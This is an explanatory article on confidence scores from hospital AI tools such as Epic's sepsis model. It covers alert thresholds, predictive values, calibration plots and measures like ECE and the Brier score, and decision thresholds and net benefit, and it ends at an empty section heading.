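# AI Confidence Scores in Hospital Diagnosis: Calibration, Thresholds and Clinical Decisions

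## What is an AI confidence score, and where does it enter a diagnosis?

Many of the AI tools that hospitals use in diagnosis produce a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely a disease, an event or an answer is. A program that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail, gives each patient a score out of 100. A program that reads mammograms rates how suspicious a spot on the image is, and a language model may attach a confidence of 90% to its diagnosis. Scores that look the same on a screen can mean different things. Some are true probabilities, so about 30% of the patients who get a score of 30% turn out to have the condition. Others only rank patients, so a 30 means little more than "higher than 20".

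### From a number to an action

Suppose a 68-year-old woman is on a hospital ward with pneumonia, and at 2 p.m. her sepsis score is 30. The score comes from version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records. The model combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists inputs including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so her 30 is one of many. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a study of 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, reports a median of 93 scores per patient at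 the University of Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

Nothing follows from a score until the hospital has set a threshold, the score at or above which it acts. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and each health system then picks its own. With a threshold of 25 the woman's score raises an alert. With 35 it does not. Real hospitals could easily differ by that much: when Wong and colleagues looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system, they got 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. (Each system had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the same woman might not have scored 30 in all four.)

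Each hospital also chooses what the doctor sees next. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, built its alerts around Epic's sepsis algorithm from 2021. Ochsner sorted patients into four bands of risk, and only the top two trigger an interrupting alert, orange for high risk and red for very high. The doctor sees a sentence describing the patient's risk of sepsis as high or very high instead of a number, along with vital signs, laboratory data and a prompt to start the sepsis protocol. The doctor can decline, and answering that the patient does not have sepsis or already has adequate treatment silences the alert for 24 hours.

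The nurse gets a different alert, with three questions: do the symptoms suggest infection, are at least two listed signs present, and is there organ dysfunction that a chronic condition does not explain? If the nurse answers yes to all three, a protocol allows them to order a blood lactate test, check vital signs more often and start a timer that the whole team sees. Over six months in 2022, nurses answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients, and treatment under the protocol began for 39 of them. For 182 of the others, the stated reason for not starting it was that the patient was already receiving appropriate care. These results do not include deaths, but they show how much human judgement is involved in deciding whether a score leads to treatment.

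### The kinds of tool, and how many hospitals have them

Epic's model is a risk score in the electronic health record. It uses data that staff already enter, and it usually estimates the chance of a future event.

Image-reading tools assess a scan for signs of disease that is already present. They give a suspicion score to the whole image or to a region they mark. The scale depends on the manufacturer, with some products using 1 to 10 and others 0 to 100.

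A language model's confidence score can be part of the text it generates. When asked how sure it is, the model generates a figure such as "90%" in the same way as the rest of its answer. Researchers call this verbalised confidence. Whether these figures track accuracy has to be tested separately by experiment.

The record-based kind is already common in US hospitals. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey of health IT, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals reported predictive AI integrated with their record system, up from 66% a year earlier, and 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from their record vendor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 round and found that 69% of hospitals had predictive AI of any kind, integrated or not, and that 74% of those had vendor models.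 The share with predictive AI integrated with the record system was 57%, but the questions appear to have changed between rounds, so the drop from 71% is poor evidence that hospitals are giving these tools up.

In the same survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their health, and 55% used it to help interpret images. Use of generative AI, which includes language models, had grown to 77%. Most of that growth came from software that drafts clinical notes from recorded visits, so the 77% doesn't measure how many hospitals use a language model to propose diagnoses. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were running version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025 and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

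### What reaches the screen

Ochsner's doctors saw a colour and a sentence, but other tools can display their results quite differently. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed papers on 130 tools that clinicians use or that developers have released to the public. Of these, 96 gave a number and 64 gave a class such as "low risk" or "high risk". These counts include 33 tools that gave both, so 31 gave a class without a number.

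QRISK3, a British calculator for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, gives more detail than most tools that show a number. It shows the risk as a percentage and as a number of people out of 100, draws those 100 people, and compares the patient with a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Most tools in the review gave only a probability. Many added colours, but their meaning varies between tools. Green means a low surgical risk in one tool, while a greener display in another means a smaller error in the estimate.

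A class or flag depends on a threshold that the doctor usually cannot see. If an alert fires at a score of 25, patients scoring 25 and 90 can trigger the same message, while patients scoring 1 and 24 trigger none. The rule is not easy to look up either, since only 35 of the papers explained how the tool assigned its classes. Gray and colleagues judged the cut-offs arbitrary in 17 of those. One tool labelled every probability below 50% "low risk", which would include a patient with a 49% chance of the event. The review covered published tools, many of them online calculators, so its proportions may not hold for the commercial software on hospital wards.

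### Two meanings of confidence

A confidence score can be ambiguous, because "confidence" can mean either the probability of disease or the probability that the tool's answer is right. Suppose a tool reads a chest X-ray and estimates a 10% probability of pneumonia. Its answer is "no pneumonia", which by the same estimate has a 90% probability of being right. The screen could show either figure as "confidence".

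When there are only two possible answers, a doctor who knows which answer the score refers to can find the other's score by subtraction. With more than two, subtraction gives only the combined score for the remaining answers. If a language model gives a confidence of 60% for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, the other 40% is shared among all other explanations. A doctor deciding whether to test for a heart attack needs to know how much of that 40% applies to heart attack.

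Clinicians deciding on a test or treatment need the probability of the disease. A 10% chance of something dangerous may well justify a test, even though the patient is far more likely not to have it. The probability that the tool's answer is right is useful for deciding whether to rely on the tool in this case or hand the case to a person. Gray and colleagues also make this distinction for language models. They attribute a model's uncertainty to its training data and parameters, and argue that developers must treat it differently from uncertainty about the patient.

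Even a simple disease probability can be ambiguous. Gray and colleagues entered a patient into BASH-GN, a calculator for sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep), and got "30.9%" with the label "low risk". They could read this as meaning that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that this patient has it for 31% of the time asleep. The calculator also doesn't show how uncertain the figure is. An interval of 29% to 33% would suggest a stable estimate, whereas 5% to 95% would be a reason to ignore the tool. Very few of the tools in the review showed an interval.

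### A thousand hospital stays

Once a threshold has turned scores into flags, anyone with the patients' later records can count how often the flags were right. Tuttle and colleagues did this for 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston in 2024. Epic's model was running silently there, which means that it calculated scores but no clinician saw them, and the researchers took 25 as the threshold. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, their results look like this:

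| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 25 or more) | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Not flagged (score below 25) | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients being assessed who have the condition, here 33 in 1,000, or 3.3%. It varies with the patients included and the definition of sepsis. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* tested a sepsis predictor that uses a language model. Among its 754 emergency encounters, the prevalence was 18.4%. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to a single set of encounters and got 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%.

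Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags: 20 of 33, or 61% (62% in the study, before rounding to whole patients). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag: 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Both are calculated within the columns of the table, which group patients by whether they have sepsis, and the doctor does not know that.

A doctor looking at an alert needs the values calculated from the table's rows. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 20 of 140, or about 14%, which means six false alarms for each true one. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, here 847 of 860, or 98.5%. That is only slightly higher than the 96.7% accuracy a doctor would achieve without the tool by declaring all 1,000 patients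 free of sepsis.

PPV follows from the other quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The first product gives the true alarms, and the second gives the false alarms. When a disease is rare, the group without it is very large, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

In the table, "patient" means a whole stay, represented by its highest score. That score comes from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and from the entire stay for everyone else. Tuttle and colleagues also judged the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. PPV then fell to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The hourly count also depends on choices, such as the eight-hour window, but it is closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences.

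### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Lowering the threshold moves patients from the bottom row of the table to the top, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. To judge a score independently of any threshold, researchers measure its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

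Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and a model can rank patients perfectly while being badly calibrated. Suppose two of ten patients have sepsis, and a model gives those two a probability of 60% each and the other eight 50% each. Both septic patients score higher than all the others, so the AUROC is 1. But the probabilities add up to 5.2 expected cases when there were two, and none of the eight patients given 50% had sepsis. Dividing every score by ten reduces the expected number of cases to 0.52 but leaves the AUROC at 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Conversely, a model that gives all ten patients 20% predicts the number of cases exactly but is useless for deciding whom to see first.

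Epic's sepsis score ranks patients well by risk, but it is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and they state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A threshold of 9 out of 100 best balanced sensitivity and specificity, and 11.4% of the encounters that reached it involved sepsis.

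A score of 30 does not by itself mean that the woman has a 30% chance of sepsis. The Boston PPV of 14.5% is an average over every stay that reached 25, including those that peaked at 90, so it is not her probability either. If the score ranks patients at all well, a patient who never gets past 30 should have a lower risk than that average. To estimate her risk, the hospital would have to check how many of its earlier patients who scored about 30 had sepsis.

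## How can one tell whether a score is calibrated?

One can check a single score, such as 30, by counting how many earlier patients with about that score had sepsis. A calibration plot repeats the count across the whole range of scores.

### Building and reading a calibration plot

*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, a study of models that predict hospital readmission, describes the usual way to build a calibration plot. The researcher sorts patients by predicted probability and divides them into ten groups of equal size. For each group, the researcher calculates the average predicted probability and the share of patients who had the predicted event. Each group becomes one point on the plot, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis.

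If the predictions match reality, the points lie on the diagonal. The model overestimated risk in groups whose points fall below the diagonal and underestimated it in groups whose points fall above. Ten points give a coarse picture that depends on where the group boundaries are, so many researchers instead fit a smooth curve to the individual outcomes.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows both versions of the calibration plot for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Almost the whole curve lay above the diagonal, so the model's estimates were too low for women at low, medium and high risk.

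### Four levels of calibration

In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. A model can therefore pass a test at one level and fail at the next.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. One way to check it is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the expected number, which is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, with 434 cancers observed and about 353 expected. Mean calibration is a weak test, because a model that gave every one of these women a 49% risk would pass.

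Weak calibration also requires the right spread, with predictions neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Researchers check this by fitting an equation to the outcomes:

logit(observed probability) = α + β × logit(predicted probability)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, being too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. For example, if α is 0 and the slope is 0.5, the event would occur in 75% of patients given a 90% risk and in 25% of those given a 10% risk. Slopes below 1 often come from overfitting, where a model too complex for its development data has fitted random noise that does not recur in new patients. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are not extreme enough.

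The calibration intercept is the value of α when β is fixed at 1, and it shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Its ideal value is 0. A negative intercept indicates overestimation and a positive one underestimation. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its spread was about right but its level was too low. If the shift of 0.81 applied evenly across the range, a stated risk of 10% would correspond to a real risk of about 20%. (Not everyone reads the sign this way. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a positive intercept as overestimation, so it is worth checking the sign against the plot.)

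A model's predicted risks can be wrong in both their average level and their spread. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its calibration intercept was −1.04, which means it overestimated risk on average, and its calibration slope was 0.63, which means its predictions were too extreme.

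A slope of 1 does not guarantee that a score is calibrated. If a model adds the same positive amount to every patient's correct log-odds, every prediction is too high but the slope is still exactly 1. Even when the slope and intercept are both ideal, the curve may not be near the diagonal, because errors in different parts of the range can balance out. Yet Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope presented it as a measure of calibration.

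The plot shows whether a score is moderately calibrated, meaning that predicted and observed risk agree at every value. Strong calibration requires them to agree for every combination of patient characteristics the model uses. Van Calster and colleagues call that utopian, since no dataset contains enough patients of every kind. A hospital can aim for moderate calibration and then draw separate plots for the patient groups it is most concerned about.

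### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a grouped plot to one number, the average distance between stated and observed probability:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |oₘ − pₘ|

The sum runs over the groups, which researchers call bins. Bin m contains nₘ of the n total cases, with an average stated probability of pₘ and an observed frequency of oₘ. If the score expresses confidence in an answer, oₘ is the share of answers that were right.

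Suppose a tool gives 100 diagnoses. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them, of which 75% are right, and 60% confidence for the other 40, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

On average, the stated confidence differs from the observed frequency by 11 percentage points. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so a tool whose confidence was too low by the same amounts would also get 0.11.

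A low ECE does not make a tool useful. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a model that always predicts the overall frequency has an ECE of 0. In the example, 67 of the 100 diagnoses are right, so a tool that gave every diagnosis a score of 67% would have an ECE of 0 but would not show which diagnoses to double-check.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes account of this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

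Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For case i, pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the event occurred or the answer was right, and 0 if not. A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The 100 diagnoses above have a Brier score of 0.226.

When all the cases in a group share the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

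Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the overall frequency, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the cases, so no tool can change it.

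The table compares the tool in the example with two alternatives. One keeps the tool's two groups but states the correct confidence for each, and the other states 67% confidence for every diagnosis.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.11 | 0.0145 | 0.0096 | 0.2211 | 0.2260 |
| 75% or 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.2211 | 0.2115 |
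| Always 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2211 | 0.2211 |

The original tool has a worse Brier score than the one that always states 67%, because its overconfidence raises the score more than its ability to separate safer from riskier answers lowers it. Correcting the labels removes the overconfidence, and the tool then has the best score of the three. ECE cannot distinguish the second row from the third. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), a paper on models that read medical images, describes why the difference matters: if two models are wrong equally often, only the one that lowers its confidence when it is about to be wrong helps a doctor decide which cases to re-examine.

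Brier scores are hard to compare between groups of patients because they depend partly on prevalence. At a prevalence of 50%, predicting the average risk for everyone gives a score of 0.25. At the 3.3% prevalence of sepsis in the Boston hospitals, the same method gives 0.032, which looks excellent even though the method has no skill. The scaled Brier score corrects for this. It divides the model's score by the score from predicting the average risk, then subtracts the result from 1, so 0 means no improvement over that prediction and 1 means perfect predictions.

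### Two models that swap places

ECE and the Brier score can rank two models in opposite orders. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave 200 cases of autoimmune blistering disease of the mouth to two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3. Each case included a photograph and clinical information, but not the biopsy results that had established the diagnosis. The models had to choose among four diseases, give each one a probability, and separately rate their confidence as low (0–49%), moderate (50–79%) or high (80–100%).

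Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Claude also had the lower Brier score, 0.0468 against 0.0558, although the difference could be due to chance. Gemini had a clearly better ECE, 0.083 against 0.251.

Part of the mismatch could come from what the measures cover, since this Brier score averages over all four diseases and the ECE looks only at the top diagnosis. But Claude also had a slightly lower Brier score for the top diagnosis alone, 0.104 against 0.109. The confidence levels suggest a better explanation:

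| Stated confidence | Claude: cases | Claude: right | Gemini: cases | Gemini: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 18 | 22.2% | 0 | – |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 94 | 97.9% | 72 | 72.2% |
| High (80–100%) | 88 | 100% | 128 | 93.8% |

Claude's confidence was far too low in the moderate band, where it was right almost every time, and this greatly increases its ECE. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well: 14 of its 16 errors were among the 18 low-confidence cases. Gemini's moderate band matched its label, but 8 of its 28 errors came with high confidence. Gemini would be better for a doctor who reads the percentage literally, while Claude would be better for picking out cases for a second look. Claude's problem is also easier to fix, because a hospital can rescale probabilities that are too low, but no rescaling that keeps their order can improve how well they rank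 right answers above wrong ones.

Abou-Bakr and colleagues did not interpret the calibration slope for Claude because the fitted slope becomes unstable when scores separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Their test set contained 50 cases of each disease and no patients with anything else, so neither model's figures would apply to an ordinary clinic.

### Why AUROC cannot reveal miscalibration

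Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same whether rescaling makes the probabilities worse or better. Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities with the intercept-and-slope equation, and the O:E ratio went from 1.23 to 1.00, ECE from 0.091 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. AUROC was 0.911 before and after. (The corrected figures are somewhat flattering, because they come from the same 894 women whose outcomes determined the correction.)

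A model can have a higher AUROC than another but be less well calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but Framingham overestimated risk while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for it under Framingham, compared with 110 under QRISK2.

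### When a good result misleads

Binning can hide errors because opposite errors within a bin can cancel out, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns. Suppose a bin covers predictions from 0 to 20%. It contains 100 patients given a 5% probability of disease, of whom 15 have it, and 100 given 15%, of whom 5 have it. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 10%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the model gave the lower probability to the group with more disease.

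Narrower bins would separate those patients, but they hold fewer cases, so chance creates gaps where none exist. If a model correctly gives a 30% risk to every patient in bins of ten, the observed share will still miss 30% by about 11 percentage points on average. This perfect model would have roughly the same ECE as the overconfident tool in the worked example. *V-ECE* (2026) describes this upward bias. It probably also explains why the corrected ADNEX ECE of 0.017 lies below its own 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.050, because the interval came from repeatedly resampling the women, which adds noise. Smoothing avoids bins but requires other choices, and according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate the squared form of the error without assumptions. Two ECE values are therefore comparable only if they use the same bins and similar numbers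 of patients.

Because ECE weights each group by its size, it can also be low when a tool for an uncommon condition is badly calibrated for high-risk patients. Among 1,000 patients, a model might correctly give 980 a risk of 2% and give the other 20 a risk of 80%, when only 8 of those 20 have the disease. The model states twice the true risk for the patients on whom doctors will act, yet its ECE is only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. A histogram of the scores under the calibration plot at least shows how few patients the right-hand end of the curve is based on.

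Averages can also hide errors in subgroups. If a model gives a score of 20% to 500 younger and 500 older patients, and 50 of the younger and 150 of the older have the disease, the plot looks perfect because the overall rate is 20%. But the rate is 10% in the younger group and 30% in the older one, so the score is wrong for both. Separate plots for each group reveal the error. *Assessing calibration and bias* reports this kind of check for a malnutrition model in use at a large health system, comparing patients by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance.

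Subgroups should depend on what the doctor knows beforehand, though, such as age or ward. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients, and argue that models with low overall ECE were severely miscalibrated for individual conditions. The concern is reasonable, but their class-level measure appears to group patients by whether they actually had the condition. Even a perfectly calibrated model would fail that test, because everyone in one group has the condition, so a correct prediction of 30% counts as an error of 70 points.

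A calibration curve needs many patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 with the event and 200 without. At a sepsis prevalence of 3.3%, 200 cases would take about 6,000 hospital stays. For smaller datasets, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common significance test of calibration, because its p-value does not show the size or direction of the error. With few patients, the test will often miss miscalibration, and researchers may then wrongly claim good calibration.

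### One patient's risk

Even with plenty of data, calibration describes groups of patients, not individual patients. Suppose one model uses only a woman's age and gives her a 10% risk of ovarian cancer, while another also uses her ultrasound and gives 40%. Both models can be well calibrated, because 10% can be the rate among women her age and 40% the rate among women her age with similar ultrasound results. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, since a person belongs to many groups with different risks.

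Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much such estimates can differ. They defined 594 ways to build an ovarian cancer model, varying the statistical method, how the data were handled and defined, and the hospital that supplied the patients. They used 100 random training samples for each and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 real patients.

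When only the training sample varied, more data removed most of the disagreement between models about a patient's risk. The range containing the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates shrank from an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients to 4 with 10,000. When the other choices varied too, the average range was 39 points even with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it was 99. For the average patient, about 11% of the models gave an estimate on the opposite side of a 10% threshold from the majority. Yet the models' average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93, and their average calibration was about the same as when only the sample varied.

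The larger training sets were synthetic, and the cancer was common in this group (37%), which tends to widen the ranges. But all the models used the same six predictors, and varying those would probably have increased the disagreement. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model that leads to better decisions on average is still worth using, but that doctors should treat its figure for one patient as much less certain than it looks.

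### The measures recommended in 2025

With so many measures to choose from, a developer could report whichever flatters the model. The 2024 paper on ADNEX appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It assesses 32 measures and recommends four items as essential:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives, over a range of thresholds
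- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event

Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no incorrect set of probabilities can score better on average than the correct one. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or fully account for the harm each kind of error does. Seventeen measures met both criteria. The F1 score, a popular combination of sensitivity and PPV, met neither.

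Classification accuracy is an improper measure, so it can get worse when a model's probabilities get better. Correcting ADNEX's probabilities made them more accurate, but at a threshold of 10% the share of women it classified correctly fell from 79% to 69%. The correction raised many women's estimated risk above 10%, so the model caught more cancers but also flagged many more benign tumours. Classification accuracy treats a missed cancer and a flagged benign tumour as equally bad, although a 10% threshold makes sense only if missing a cancer is much worse. Net benefit, which weights the two errors appropriately, barely changed (0.443 to 0.444).

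The plot is preferable to ECE because a single number does not show the kind or direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues favour a smoothed curve with confidence intervals and accept ECE, the intercept and the slope as extras. They also rate ECE as strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best value. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that a model can achieve a perfect ECE by giving every patient the average risk. They consider the Brier score sound and most useful for comparing models on the same patients. Net benefit is on the list because good discrimination and calibration do not establish that acting on a model's scores leads to better decisions.

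## What threshold should trigger action, and what does miscalibration cost?

A calibrated score gives the probability of disease, but whether to act also depends on how much a sick patient would gain from the action and how much a healthy patient would lose. A 10% risk may be high enough to justify a blood test but far too low to justify surgery.

### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of acting on one who does not, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability of disease is p, the action brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worth taking when the benefit is larger:

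p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

If B is 9 and H is 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Only the ratio matters, so B = 90 and H = 10 would give the same result. Pauker and Kassirer published this model in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) retraces its derivation.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites an example for colorectal cancer. It scores a missed cancer at −100, a cancer found early at −11, an unnecessary investigation, which can cause bleeding or perforate the colon, at −1, and a healthy person left alone at 0. Investigating someone with cancer therefore gains 89 points and investigating someone without it loses 1, so the threshold for investigating is a 1/90, or about 1.1%, probability of cancer.

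A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who uses it accepts up to nine false alarms for each true case found. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. They use "threshold probability" to mean the risk at which action becomes worthwhile. This probability equals the threshold on a tool's score only if the score is calibrated.

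A more effective treatment lowers the threshold probability. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. At 10%, it prevents one attack for each side effect it causes. If it prevented 20% of attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

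The threshold here is the treatment's harm divided by its relative risk reduction. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this formula is right whenever a treatment is meant to prevent the event that defines the disease, because the original formula would count that event twice, in the probability and in the benefit. They also add a weight for the patient's values. Someone who considers the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack would have a threshold of 20% for the first drug instead of 10%.

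Neither formula contains the tool's accuracy or the prevalence of the disease. Many researchers still choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine, and implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence. They also see no basis in decision theory for requiring a fixed sensitivity such as 90%, since the resulting threshold could vary widely with specificity and prevalence.

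### Test, treat or do neither

A doctor can often order a further test before deciding on treatment. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this situation in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between that and the higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should test before deciding. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

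Suppose, as an invented example, that B is 9 and H is 1, and that a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The test itself does a harm of 0.05, one-twentieth of the harm of unnecessary treatment. Testing and then treating everyone with a positive result has an expected value of:

0.9 × 9p − 0.1 × (1 − p) − 0.05

Testing is better than doing nothing when p is more than about 2%. Treating straight away is worth 9p − (1 − p), which exceeds the value of testing when p is above about 47%. Without the test, the only threshold would be 10%. With it, a patient at 5% gets a test instead of nothing, and a patient at 30% gets a test instead of immediate treatment.

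The right threshold for an alert therefore depends on the action it triggers. If a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to check vital signs and order a blood test, H is the harm of those steps, which is much smaller than the harm of a course of antibiotics.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit measures how useful a tool's flags are at a chosen threshold probability t:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

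TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients assessed. The factor t / (1 − t) equals H/B, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one true positive.

This example is also invented. A hospital assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick, and acts on every score at or above 10%, the correct threshold probability for its action. The table compares calibrated scores with two distorted versions, one too high and one too low. All three rank the patients in the same order.

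| Scores | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80 | 320 | 0.044 |
| Overstated | 95 | 755 | 0.011 |
| Understated | 30 | 20 | 0.028 |

The calibrated scores give 0.080 − 0.320/9 = 0.044, which is worth as much as finding 44 sick patients per 1,000 with no false alarms.

The overstated scores flag another 450 people, of whom only 15 (3.3%) are sick. The understated scores flag only the 50 patients at highest risk and leave out the next 350, although 14% of those are sick and action is worthwhile from 10%. In this example, overstating risk loses twice as much net benefit as understating it, even though it misses only five sick patients.

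Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves in 2006, in *Decision curve analysis*. A decision curve plots a tool's net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on nobody. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of 0. Acting on everyone has a positive net benefit when the threshold is below the prevalence and a negative one when it is above.

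*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces these comparisons to two checks. A tool does better than acting on nobody if its PPV is above the threshold probability, and better than acting on everyone if the share of unflagged patients who are sick is below it. In the Boston sepsis data, about 14% of flagged stays and 1.5% of unflagged stays involved sepsis. Alerts at a score of 25 would therefore beat both alternatives only if the threshold probability is between 1.5% and 14%.

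Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose a threshold. Some researchers have found that a model did best between 30% and 40%, and concluded that patients should be treated if their risk is above that range. Researchers should instead decide first which thresholds are reasonable, given the harms and benefits, and then check whether the model does best across all of them. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues plot the curve only up to 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk of high-grade cancer before accepting a biopsy.

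Net benefit leaves out the burden of using the tool unless the researcher subtracts it. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 50, the burden is 1/50, or 0.02, which would remove almost half of the net benefit of 0.044 in the example. The burden would be much smaller for a score that a computer calculates from existing records.

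### When a model is worse than no model

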